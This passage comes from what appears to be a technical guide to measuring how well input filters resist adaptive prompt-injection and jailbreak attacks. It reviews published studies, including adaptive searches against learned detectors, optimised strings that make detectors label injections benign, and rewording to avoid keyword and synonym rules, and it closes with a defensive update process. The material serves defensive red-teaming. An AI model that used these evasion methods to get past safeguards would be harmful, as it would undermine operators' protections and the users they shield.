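With the filter on, the adaptive attacker achieved 2 of the 100 objectives within one attempt at each, 30 within 10 attempts, 49 within 25 and 61 within 50. Successful searches took a median of 11 attempts, but that excludes the 39 objectives on which the attacker failed 50 times. The median over all 100 objectives is about 27, where ASR@*k* reaches 50%. When an attacker achieves fewer than half the objectives, the tester can only report that the median is above the budget.

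The run stopped each search at its first success, so it used 2,875 attempts instead of 5,000. Each attempt cost two cents for the attacker model, the endpoint and the judge combined, so the run cost $57.50, or 94 cents per objective achieved. Counting only the 925 attempts in successful searches would give 30 cents, but an attacker can't know in advance which searches will succeed.

Of the 2,875 inputs, 1,150 passed the filter, a bypass rate of 40%. More than two thirds of the inputs came from the 39 unsuccessful searches, because those never stopped early. The rate therefore mostly reflects the hardest objectives. The tester can also report the share of objectives for which at least one input passed, which gives every objective the same weight.

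### Separating adaptation from repetition

The adaptive attacker achieved 58 more objectives than the fixed corpus, but it also made up to 50 times as many attempts. To separate the effect of feedback from that of repetition, a control used the same attacker model to write 50 different inputs for each objective without learning the results. It achieved 44 objectives, 41 more than the corpus, so repetition accounts for that much of the gain and adaptation for the remaining 17. The control achieved only 2 objectives on the first attempt, so its inputs were individually no better than the corpus.

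The difference between the control and the adaptive attacker can be more than chance even though their intervals overlap, from 51% to 54%. Both attackers had the same objectives, so the tester can compare them objective by objective. Suppose both achieved 40 of the objectives, the adaptive attacker alone achieved another 21, and the control alone achieved another 4. If feedback made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. From the paired data, the adaptive attacker's estimated advantage is 17 points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 26.

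Repeating a prompt can be an effective attack on its own. For *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a team mostly from Microsoft Research sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts, undisguised, to Llama 2 7B Chat. They sampled 50 replies to each at a high temperature, and for 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study had tried 17 jailbreak methods on the same model with about 50 attempts each. The best reached 88%, and most were below 60%. The two studies used slightly different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but many of the jailbreak methods may have been less effective than repeating the undisguised prompt.

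A fixed-signature filter gives the same verdict each time it receives an identical input, so resending one input is a poor control. The control should reword each attempt, as Zymet and colleagues did when they gave random combination the same 10,000 trials as their adaptive method.

### Predicting the effect of more attempts

If every attempt at an objective has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

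1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success against every objective, the expected attack success rate after 50 attempts (ASR@50) is 64%. If half the objectives have a 4% chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 2%, but the expected ASR@50 is 44%, because the first half reaches 87% and the second stays at zero. Further attempts at an objective that has already been achieved don't raise the ASR, so for a given average chance, the ASR is highest when all objectives are equally vulnerable.

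The team at Microsoft Research found the same effect in real data. They sampled 49 replies to each of 100 prompts under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings, using two Llama 2 models. The average success rate for one reply stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. Many prompts became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 attempts.

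In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why the ASR often climbs slowly. For any single objective, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, *k*. Averaged over many objectives, the failure rate can shrink much more slowly, as a power of *k*, if enough objectives have a tiny chance of success on each attempt. In data on 159 harmful requests, most of the models they examined followed this pattern. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every request eventually succeeded against it, so no very hard requests slowed the curve.

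Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this idea to predict the results of large attacks from small ones. They assume that the chances for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They estimate its parameter *α*, which describes how many requests have chances near zero, from the number of successes per request. The prediction for *N* attempts from *n* is then

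ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*)(*n*/*N*)*ᵅ*.

From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for the same test.)

The assumption about the hardest objectives can change a forecast completely. Starting from an ASR@50 of 44%, the forecast for 500 attempts could be any of these:

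| Assumption about the objectives | Forecast ASR@500 |
|---|---|
| All have the same chance per attempt | 99.7% |
| Chances follow a beta distribution with *α* = 0.4 | 78% |
| Half have a 4% chance and half have none | 50% |

The tester can't tell from the ASR@50 alone which row is right. Counting successes per objective helps, so the tester should let the control continue after a first success. Even then, 50 attempts aren't enough to distinguish an impossible objective from one that is very unlikely to succeed. An objective with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt will produce no success in 50 attempts about 95% of the time.

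The formula from Feng and colleagues also assumes independent attempts, so it can't predict the results of an adaptive attack, in which each attempt depends on earlier ones. A tester who needs the adaptive ASR at 500 attempts has to make 500 attempts, at least on a sample of objectives.

Testing attacks with only a few attempts can also rank them wrongly for an attacker who keeps trying. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, random alterations to a prompt's text did worse than an attack called ADV-LLM on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

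### Technique coverage

An attacker could achieve 61 objectives with 61 versions of the same technique, and ASR wouldn't show this. A tester therefore also needs to measure technique coverage, the share of listed techniques that succeeded at least once. Coverage depends on which techniques are on the list.

AutoPI, which Damianakis and Psounis published in November 2026, uses their own taxonomy of prompt injections, with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Each class covers one thing the attacker changes in the injected text: how the instruction is given, the text's apparent source, its legibility, the reason given for complying, the situation described or the form of reply demanded. Classification does not depend on the attacker's goal or where the text appears, so a fake error message counts as the same technique in an email and on a web page.

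AutoPI first tries a fixed injection. An attacker model then writes one injection for each sub-technique in a taxonomy. If an injection fails, the model uses a judge's comments to write up to three variants of it. AutoPI makes at most 529 attempts per scenario, which pairs one user task with one attacker's goal. A second version doesn't use the taxonomy and makes up to 601 attempts with the fixed injection and rewrites of it.

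Damianakis and Psounis compared both versions with three recent adaptive attackers on the agent benchmark AgentDojo, using Qwen3.6-35B as the target. PIMiner builds a library of strategies before the attack, Climbing the Hill (CtH) trains an attacker model with reinforcement learning, and AutoDojo refines its injections during the run.

| Attacker | Techniques that succeeded | ASR at comparable compute | Attempts per scenario for that ASR |
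|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full taxonomy | 31 of 34 (91%) | 42.9% | 529 |
| AutoPI, rewrites only | 20 of 34 (59%) | 68.2% | 601 |
| PIMiner | 22 of 34 (65%) | 57.3% | 32 |
| CtH | 21 of 34 (62%) | 84.1% | 41 |
| AutoDojo | 21 of 34 (62%) | not run on all scenarios | not applicable |

The full version of AutoPI covered the most techniques but had the lowest ASR of the four attackers with a complete result. CtH broke almost twice as many scenarios, and over 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority.

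Only the attack success rates (ASRs) come from runs at comparable compute. The coverage figures come from a separate test in which each competing attacker used more than an equal share of compute, so a larger computing budget doesn't explain AutoPI's lead in coverage.

Attackers given equal compute can also make very different numbers of attempts. PIMiner's attacker model writes about 10,000 tokens per attempt, so it had compute for only 32. If a gateway limits requests, an operator should compare attackers at the same number of attempts. In that setting, CtH's 84.1% after 41 attempts looks much more serious than AutoPI's 42.9% after 529.

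AutoPI's 91% may be circular, because the same taxonomy was used to guide the attacks and to score them. To reduce this problem, Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label every successful injection without telling it which attacker had written it. They also compared equal samples of 98, because coverage tends to grow with the number of successes. In these samples, AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5. On a measure of variety that doesn't use the taxonomy, PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI across all scenarios, although AutoPI led on those that the fixed injection couldn't break. AutoPI's attacks are probably more varied, but by a smaller margin than 31 to 22 suggests.

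The results on a more robust target are much less certain. AutoPI's abstract reports an ASR 20% to 50% higher than its competitors' against Claude Haiku 5.5. In absolute numbers, AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios, while CtH and PIMiner each broke 5. On the 57 scenarios that AutoDojo also attempted, AutoPI broke 6 and AutoDojo broke 4. The Wilson intervals for 6 and 5 out of 97 overlap heavily, at about 3% to 13% and 2% to 12%, so the test doesn't show which attacker is better.

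Another tool shows a similar conflict between ASR and variety. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, describe a system that looks for indirect prompt injections in agents. It counts each combination of a harmful consequence, an injection method and a place for the injected text as one vulnerability. One part of the system explores new combinations, while another exploits promising ones by repairing and extending them. On AgentDojo, they ran each part alone and then both together:

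| Search | Share of tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A team that chose between the first two by success rate would pick the one that found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. Some of this gap was inevitable because the exploit-only search could use only the candidates from an initial analysis of the agent. The count also treats closely related findings as separate, so the same weakness reached through a calendar and an email counts twice.

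The choice of measure can also change which defence looks best. He et al. tested their full system against PI-Guard, a learned detector, and MELON, which runs the agent again with the user's request hidden and looks for actions that don't depend on it. PI-Guard lowered the success rate on AgentDojo from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed more of the distinct vulnerabilities, 18.8% compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard. Neither reduced the number of injection methods that worked at least once.

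A larger set of successful attacks may also be less useful for improving a model than a smaller one. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment in which the trained attacker PISmith found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another, RL-Hammer, found 4,282. Researchers retrained the model on each set separately, then tested both retrained versions against three unfamiliar attacks. In the worst case, the version trained on PISmith's attacks was hijacked in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the version trained on RL-Hammer's.

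The researchers say the gap arises at least partly because PISmith's attacks reword a few techniques. The test is small, and the intervals overlap (33% to 63% and 16% to 43%). The larger collection also produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

### Comparing success rates across studies

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper from Microsoft Research, sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and each must measure it accurately. Published comparisons often fail the first condition. One study reported 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for the gradient attack GCG. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies to each prompt under different settings and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG had only one reply per prompt. A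 prompt with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so the study didn't show that its method was better. The paper compares this to testing two medical treatments by measuring survival after two years for one and three years for the other.

Studies also use different denominators for the success rate. Zymet and colleagues report the share of attempts that succeed, He and colleagues the share of executed tests that succeed, and Damianakis and Psounis the share of scenarios broken at least once. In the invented example, the adaptive run's 61 successes give a rate of 61% per objective, 2.1% per attempt and 5.3% per input that passed the filter.

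Objectives can differ in difficulty, and some may not be harmful at all. The earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods used 160 prompts that supposedly violated providers' policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of those policies forbids. The study reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the political activities category. The team at Microsoft Research judged that only one of the ten prompts in that category clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable, so a high ASR on them is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

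He et al. report success rates of at most 0.7% for older attack tools and up to 54.1% for ASPIRE. The older tools attacked fixed user tasks from the benchmark, whereas ASPIRE chose its own harmful consequences and also wrote the user's request. ASPIRE may have searched better, chosen easier objectives, or done both. Giving every tool the same objectives and user requests would separate these explanations.

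Using the same judge doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because its error rates can differ between targets and attacks. Readers can rarely correct for these problems, because studies often define attack success rate ambiguously and seldom publish the results of individual attempts.

### What a report must state

A report on a filter test should let a reader recalculate its main figures and repeat the test. It needs to state:

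- the objectives, where they came from and the condition for success of each;
- the versions and settings of the model, filter, attacker model and judge, and the dates of the run;
- what the attacker knew about the filter and what feedback it received after each attempt;
- the number of attempts allowed per objective, whether the search stopped at the first success, and how the tester counted errors and time-outs;
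- the results of the static attack, the adaptive attack and the control without feedback, each with the filter on and off;
- the filter bypass rate and the end-to-end ASR, with the numerator and denominator of each;
- ASR at several values of *k*, with intervals, and the variation between repeated runs;
- the median number of attempts to first success over all objectives, and the cost per success with failed searches included;
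- the judge's measured error rates for each target and attack, and the ASR before and after correction;
- the FPR on ordinary requests and on difficult ones, with the size and source of each set;
- the technique coverage, the taxonomy and version behind it, and the number of successful attacks that the tester labelled;
- any training or earlier searching that the attacker did on the same target or objectives, and its cost.

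If a reader later needs the ASR after 10 attempts instead of 50, a log of every attempt can supply it without another run.

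## What happened when fixed defences met adaptive attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, reported attacks on twelve published defences. According to most of the original papers, attacks almost never succeeded. The team adapted its attacks to each defence and raised the success rate above 90% for most of them. It published the study at USENIX Security in 2026.

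None of the twelve defences was a fixed-signature filter, so an operator who relies on a list of patterns has to work out which results would also apply to it. A few smaller studies have tested keyword rules more directly.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks or encodes the untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from trusted instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers. Another three, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks. Four are learned detectors: Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard, PI-Guard and Google's Model Armor. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a check whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know.

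Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack: gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers. For each defence, they picked the methods they expected to work best. They used evolutionary search and human attackers against the eight defences tested on the agent benchmark AgentDojo, with 80 test cases for the search. They used reinforcement learning against the other four, and also attacked one of those, RPO, with the gradient method GCG.

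The attackers had more information than an outsider would have. The evolutionary search received each detector's score and verdict. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of each defence's paper, and its reward also used the probabilities that the target assigned to particular words, which a hosted endpoint can withhold. It made 32 series of five attempts on each case.

Nasr and colleagues followed the original papers' evaluations where they could, so the benchmarks differ between defences. They warn against using the results to rank the defences.

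### Static and adaptive success rates

On AgentDojo, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. For Meta-SecAlign, the published success rate for static attacks was 2%, and the search attack reached 96%.

The full results depend heavily on the model. Each cell below gives the percentage of cases in which AgentDojo's fixed template succeeded, followed by the percentage in which the search succeeded within 800 queries. The last column shows Meta-SecAlign on its own in the first row and combined with a second defence in the others.

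| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 100 | 5 → 96 |
| Spotlighting | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 | 28 → 99 | 1 → 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 | 25 → 100 | 4 → 99 |
| MELON | 0 → 89 | 0 → 71 | 23 → 95 | 0 → 84 |

A low success rate for the static template may have little to do with the added defence. The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. The 1% rate for Spotlighting comes from combining it with Meta-SecAlign, which already limited the template's success to 5%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly affected either attack.

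The claim that the search had a success rate above 95% against both prompting defences is also wrong for GPT-5 Mini, where the rates were 47% and 69%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget, such as several parallel searches per case, would break that model too, but they didn't test this.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of adaptation from that of repeated attempts. The search had up to 800 attempts per case while the static attack had one, and there was no control that made repeated attempts without feedback.

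The reinforcement-learning attacks did at least as well on most of their targets. They succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, compared with 96% for GCG, and in every case tested against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model perform the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

MELON, a defence that compares two runs of the agent, was easier to break when the attacker model had a description of it. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search reached an attack success rate of 76% without the description. With it, the attacker model soon wrote injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and the rate rose to 95%.

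### The four learned detectors

Of the twelve defences, the detectors are most like a signature filter, because they also examine text separately from the model and block what they flag. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The last column shows how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks the agent completed.

| Detector | Static ASR | Search ASR | Median queries to success | Ordinary tasks completed |
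|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PI-Guard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The paper describes attack success rates above 90% against the first three detectors, though its results table lists two of them at 90%. PI-Guard was the most resistant, with the search achieving success rates between 49% and 64% against it on the other three models. But the agent with PI-Guard completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended one.

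Nasr and colleagues conclude that all four detectors substantially harm the agent's usefulness. Their figures don't support this for Prompt Guard, which reduced Gemini's usefulness by two percentage points. But Prompt Guard and Model Armor also stopped very little of the static attack, so an operator could have found their weakness on this benchmark without adaptive testing.

The detectors slowed the search. Among successful searches, the median number of queries before a success rose from 13 to between 21 and 46. An extra 8 to 33 queries is a small obstacle for an attacker who has an account and a few hours.

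Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office text, such as a note about a company procedure. A detector or signature that flagged them would also flag many genuine notes.

Nasr and colleagues say that their attacks also got past combinations of detectors, but the published table covers only one detector at a time.

### What people found

More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges on AgentDojo, involving ten models and five of the defences. Participants didn't know which defence was in place, if any, but they could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and whether an attack had worked. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

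The search attack and the competition overlapped on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded on every scenario. This compares one search run with up to several hundred people, each of whom could start from a different idea. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The result is good evidence that a failed automated search doesn't prove a defence secure, but it doesn't show that a typical human tester beats the search.

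Some of the scenarios were very hard even for the crowd. The competition's results include success rates of 0.0% per submission for GPT-5 behind Protect AI's detector. If anyone did succeed there, the rounded rate means each success took more than 2,000 submissions on average. The rates may also be low because they use the competition's stricter rule, which required the agent to complete the user's own task as well.

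The submission rates can't measure the effect of the defences. The success rate was higher with Prompt Guard than without it on five of six models, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash it was 23.8% with the detector and 9.3% without. The detector probably didn't help the attackers. The organisers paid extra for the shortest working prompt, so people kept submitting variants of attacks that already worked, and may have done so more in some challenges than in others.

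### Eight defences under white-box attack

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) attacked eight defences, using full access to the agent's model, the defence and the prompts. They tested 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence.

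Their attacks add an optimised string to the planted instruction. Against a detector, the string has two goals at once, making the agent call the attacker's tool and making the detector label the text benign. The loss combines them:

*L* = *α* *L*(attack) + (1 − *α*) *L*(detect).

Nasr and colleagues also attacked Protect AI's detector, which flagged 61% of the original injections. It flagged 1% of the injections with added strings in the tests on Vicuna and 10% in the tests on Llama3.

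Zhan and colleagues also tested two defences against strings optimised with no defence in mind, and then against strings optimised for each defence. This comparison helps isolate the effect of adaptation.

| Defence | Model | Ordinary optimised strings | Strings adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
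| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Both kinds of string came from an optimiser, so repetition alone is unlikely to explain the gap. For example, the perplexity filter flagged 65% of the ordinary strings because they were gibberish, but only 1% of strings from a method that produces more natural text.

These attacks must have overcome much of the model's own resistance as well as the defences. The original injections succeeded in only 9% of cases on the Llama3 agent with no defence, but the adapted strings succeeded in more than half even with a defence. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that white-box access is a strong assumption and that they tested each defence separately.

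### Adaptive tests of keyword rules

The studies below come closer to testing a signature filter, though each omits part of what a full test would need.

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, used eight regular expressions to filter inputs to a stub, a program that stands in for a language model. The rules stopped every jailbreak and every attempt to extract the system prompt in a small fixed set. Maiorano then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each of 60 prompts, with instructions to keep the intent but avoid the original trigger words. The share of inputs blocked fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and 25 points for system-prompt extraction. Limits on requests and tokens, which don't depend on wording, blocked as much as before.

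This attack accounted for keyword matching but didn't use the filter's responses, so it is only weakly adaptive. The fall is an average across paraphrases, but an attacker with five paraphrases needs only one to pass. Because the target was a stub, we can't tell how many paraphrases would still have worked on a model.

*Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex* (Maiorano, 2026), a follow-up by the same researcher, uses 38 attack prompts chosen because they match none of the nine patterns in a similar filter. Since all of them would pass, Maiorano switched the filter off to see how Gemini would respond. A search for refusal phrases found no refusals. A language-model judge counted between 56% and 100% of rewritten versions of some of the prompts as blocked. Getting past a filter may therefore gain the attacker very little if the model still refuses.

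One of the nine patterns catches "grandma" and "grandmother" because a well-known jailbreak uses a story about a grandmother. At the bookshop, this rule would block a customer looking for a birthday present for her grandmother, and an attacker could avoid it by writing "my mother's mother".

Munirathinam tested prompt-shield's synonym-matching detector against an attacker who can read its synonym table. The detector caught 19 of 20 ordinary attacks. Munirathinam then rewrote all 20 with synonyms missing from the table, and the detector caught none. This required no search because the table is public. The test is very small and measures only detection, and the defence's author also wrote the attacks.

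In a second test, Munirathinam shortened 20 attacks to escape a different detector, which needs at least 100 tokens to analyse writing style. The keyword rules and the synonym matcher together still caught 14 of them. Munirathinam had not adapted these attacks to the rules, so the result does not show that rules survive adaptive attacks.

*CAITLYN* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents write new detection "skills" after an attack. In one test, a language model received the source of four skills and tried to rewrite attacks that those skills had blocked. It could make up to five queries per attack, and the only reply was "blocked" or "missed". It succeeded on 38 (60%) of the 63 attacks that it had any chance of disguising.

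Another 50 blocked attacks couldn't evade the filter under the test's rules, because each rewrite had to keep the attacker's original target string and that string itself triggered detection. A fixed pattern can therefore stop an adaptive attacker who has to include a particular string, such as an account number or a web address, but an attacker who only wants to learn the killer's name doesn't have to include one.

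*CAITLYN* then used the 38 escapes to produce one new skill, which caught all of them but raised the false-positive rate from 0.4% to 2.0%. On the bookshop's traffic, wrongly flagged requests would rise from 400 to about 2,000 a month. Catching the 38 saved attacks is also easier than stopping a new round of rewriting.

The most favourable result for rules comes from *RIPA* (2026), a study of attacks on robots controlled by a language model. Its firewall has a first stage made mostly of keyword patterns. Obfuscated attacks got past it in 58 of 570 trials, or 10.2%. But the trials consisted of 19 fixed inputs, apparently sent 30 times each, and two inputs accounted for all 58 successes. An attacker who tried each input once would almost certainly find one that worked, and could then keep using it. The 10.2% average therefore makes the filter look much stronger than it would be against that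 attacker.

None of these studies runs a long, feedback-driven search against a plain regular-expression filter with a live model behind it and compares the result with an unguided control. No one seems to have published attack success rates for signature filters comparable to those Nasr and colleagues report for learned detectors.

### What carries over to signature filters

Small tests support three conclusions about fixed matchers. Rewording attacks lowers the block rate of a regular-expression filter. An attacker who can read a fixed synonym table can avoid it completely. In *CAITLYN*'s test, an attacker with the source of the rules needed only a few yes-or-no answers to disguise most of the attacks that could be disguised.

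A long search should defeat most signature filters, but this is an inference. Learned detectors can recognise some paraphrases that match no listed phrase, and a search still got past them. A signature list covers fewer wordings, so there should be more ways around it. It is also deterministic, so an input that passes once will keep passing until someone changes the rules, and the attacker can then concentrate on the model.

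One reason to be careful with this argument is that Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker each detector's confidence score, and a list of regular expressions usually has none. An attacker could compensate by copying the list, if it is public, or by learning from repeated block messages, which might take many more attempts. The argument also fails when the attack has to contain a fixed string, as *CAITLYN*'s 50 failures illustrate.

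Hiding a detector's scores probably hinders attackers less than one might expect. Competition participants never saw the scores and still succeeded, although they did see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which a hosted endpoint would normally hide. Attackers can also run three of the four detectors privately and see the scores there.

Some results depend less than others on the large computing budget. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the successful searches against each detector needed at most 46 queries, few enough for one person to type by hand. The reinforcement-learning attacks used 160 attempts on a single case, which a quota could prevent an outsider from making on the live endpoint.

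The success rates don't carry over. A 90% rate against a detector in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro depends partly on Gemini, which the same search broke in every case when there was no detector. The same filter in front of a stronger model would give a lower end-to-end rate, even if just as many inputs got past the filter.

The study also didn't show that every possible defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent commits to a plan before reading untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Those designs suit fewer tasks, but they don't depend on recognising an attack.

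### Targets that take longer to break

Some newer models resist injection better, even with no filter. Damianakis and Psounis found that AgentDojo's fixed template succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% against Claude Haiku 5.5. Adaptive attacks raised the rate on Qwen to well over half, but on Haiku the most successful one worked in only about two more scenarios than the template. The adaptive attacks came from a 35-billion-parameter open model, so a stronger attacker might do better.

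A result for a stated number of attempts is easier to interpret than a claim that a model is "robust". Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker used only text that imitates a new turn in the conversation, the model withstood it in 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently didn't use it enough. The 60% figure therefore depends on the attacker's choices as well as the model's strength.

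An adaptive test can also give a low success rate because the attack is weak. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) tests a language model that removes injected instructions from text before an agent reads it. Hand-designed adaptive attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, even though they assumed knowledge of the defence. Some attacks written by a language model succeeded, and these presented the injection as a necessary step in the user's task. Nasr and colleagues' search found the same trick against Prompt Sandwiching.

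Independent measurements of the effort needed to jailbreak models come mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours. Every system the institute tested could still be bypassed.

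The topic of the request can matter almost as much as the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker from the institute says that jailbreaking the same model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The speaker attributes the longer time to developers' effort and investment, including separate classifiers around the model, and says that more capable models aren't automatically harder to jailbreak.

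Several hours of expert work is a real obstacle, but a determined group can manage it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. On another system, the team used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts. In February 2026, the institute also announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker who spends hours finding a universal jailbreak may then need almost no extra effort for each further request.

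The bookshop can't use these figures to estimate how long its own filter would last. Developers have spent heavily on protecting their models against biological misuse, and an operator who rents such a model gets some of that protection. But nobody has invested comparably in stopping models from revealing the endings of thrillers, which is what the bookshop's filter is for.

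## Using the findings to protect an endpoint

Suppose a test confirms that the bookshop's assistant will write a character quiz whose answers reveal the killer. The owner can respond in at least five ways. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Response | Speed | Cost | Reach beyond the original example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a signature | Minutes to hours | Little work, but some false alarms | Close copies | Someone rewords the attack |
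| Retrain a detector | Hours to days | Data, computing and testing | Some new wordings | The attacker uses an unfamiliar technique |
| Train the model | Days to weeks | High, and it needs access to the weights | Possibly many wordings and entry points | The training attacks are too alike |
| Limit retries | Minutes to hours | Some persistent customers get blocked | Any attack that needs many attempts | The attacker uses several accounts or practises elsewhere |
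| Restrict what an attack can do | Days to months | Lost features and extra confirmations | Any attack that needs the restricted action | The attack does its harm with permitted actions |

The owner could immediately block messages that contain both "quiz" and "killer". That would stop people who copy the attack, but it would also block harmless messages, such as those from a book club planning a murder-mystery evening. The shop rents its model, so the owner can't retrain it and can only report the problem to the provider.

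An operator can use one finding in several ways. When OpenAI's automated attacker finds a new kind of injection, the company trains new versions of its Atlas browser agent on the attacks that still work. It also studies the record of each attack for weaknesses in its monitoring, its instructions to the model and the surrounding system. It uses attacks by outsiders in the same way.

### Releasing an update safely

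For a signature or a detector, the update loop has five steps.

1. Group the confirmed findings by technique, so that forty quizzes become one problem to fix.
2. Write new variants of each technique and set some aside for testing before anyone writes a rule.
3. Write the rule, or retrain the detector, using the remaining examples and a set of benign requests.
4. Test the result on the reserved variants, on older attacks and on benign requests that played no part in step 3.
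5. Release the update only if recall and the FPR stay within limits that the operator set beforehand.

The limit on false positives should apply to the whole filter. Twenty rules that each wrongly block a different 0.05% of requests would together block about 1,000 of the bookshop's customers a month, even though each rule looks harmless on its own.

An operator can measure how much a new rule raises the false positive rate by letting it flag live messages without blocking them. If a week's traffic includes 25,000 benign messages and the rule flags ten that the existing filter doesn't, it adds 0.04 percentage points to the rate.

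The reserved variants have to be separate from the training examples, which is easy to get wrong. Corll found that 18.6% of one baseline's evaluation data had leaked into its training data, which made the baseline look much better than it was. He fixed this by choosing the test set first and checking for identical texts before every run. That check won't find paraphrases, so an operator who generates variants with a language model should also keep all variants of an example in the same set.

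### Rapid response

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a defender can learn from very few attacks. It used six jailbreak strategies, including PAIR and Crescendo, and gave each defence as little as one successful example per strategy. A language model then summarised the example's approach and wrote similar attacks with other harmful goals, making 1,000 attempts per strategy.

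One defence fine-tuned a learned detector on these attacks. Another had a language model write regular expressions and revise them until they caught the attacks with few false alarms on known benign prompts. Given one example of each attack strategy, both defences reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold.

The researchers also tested altered versions of the strategies, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher. The fine-tuned detector still cut the attack success rate by 93.6%, compared with 99.6% for the original strategies, while the regular expressions lost much more of their effect. Adding 1,000 generated attempts per strategy lowered the detector's average attack success rate from 12% to about 1.3%, but only roughly halved the rate for regular expressions.

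The fine-tuned detector barely increased refusals of benign requests, probably in part because its benign training and test prompts came from the same collection, WildChat. The researchers had also chosen the altered attacks in advance. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the response works may find ways to exploit it.

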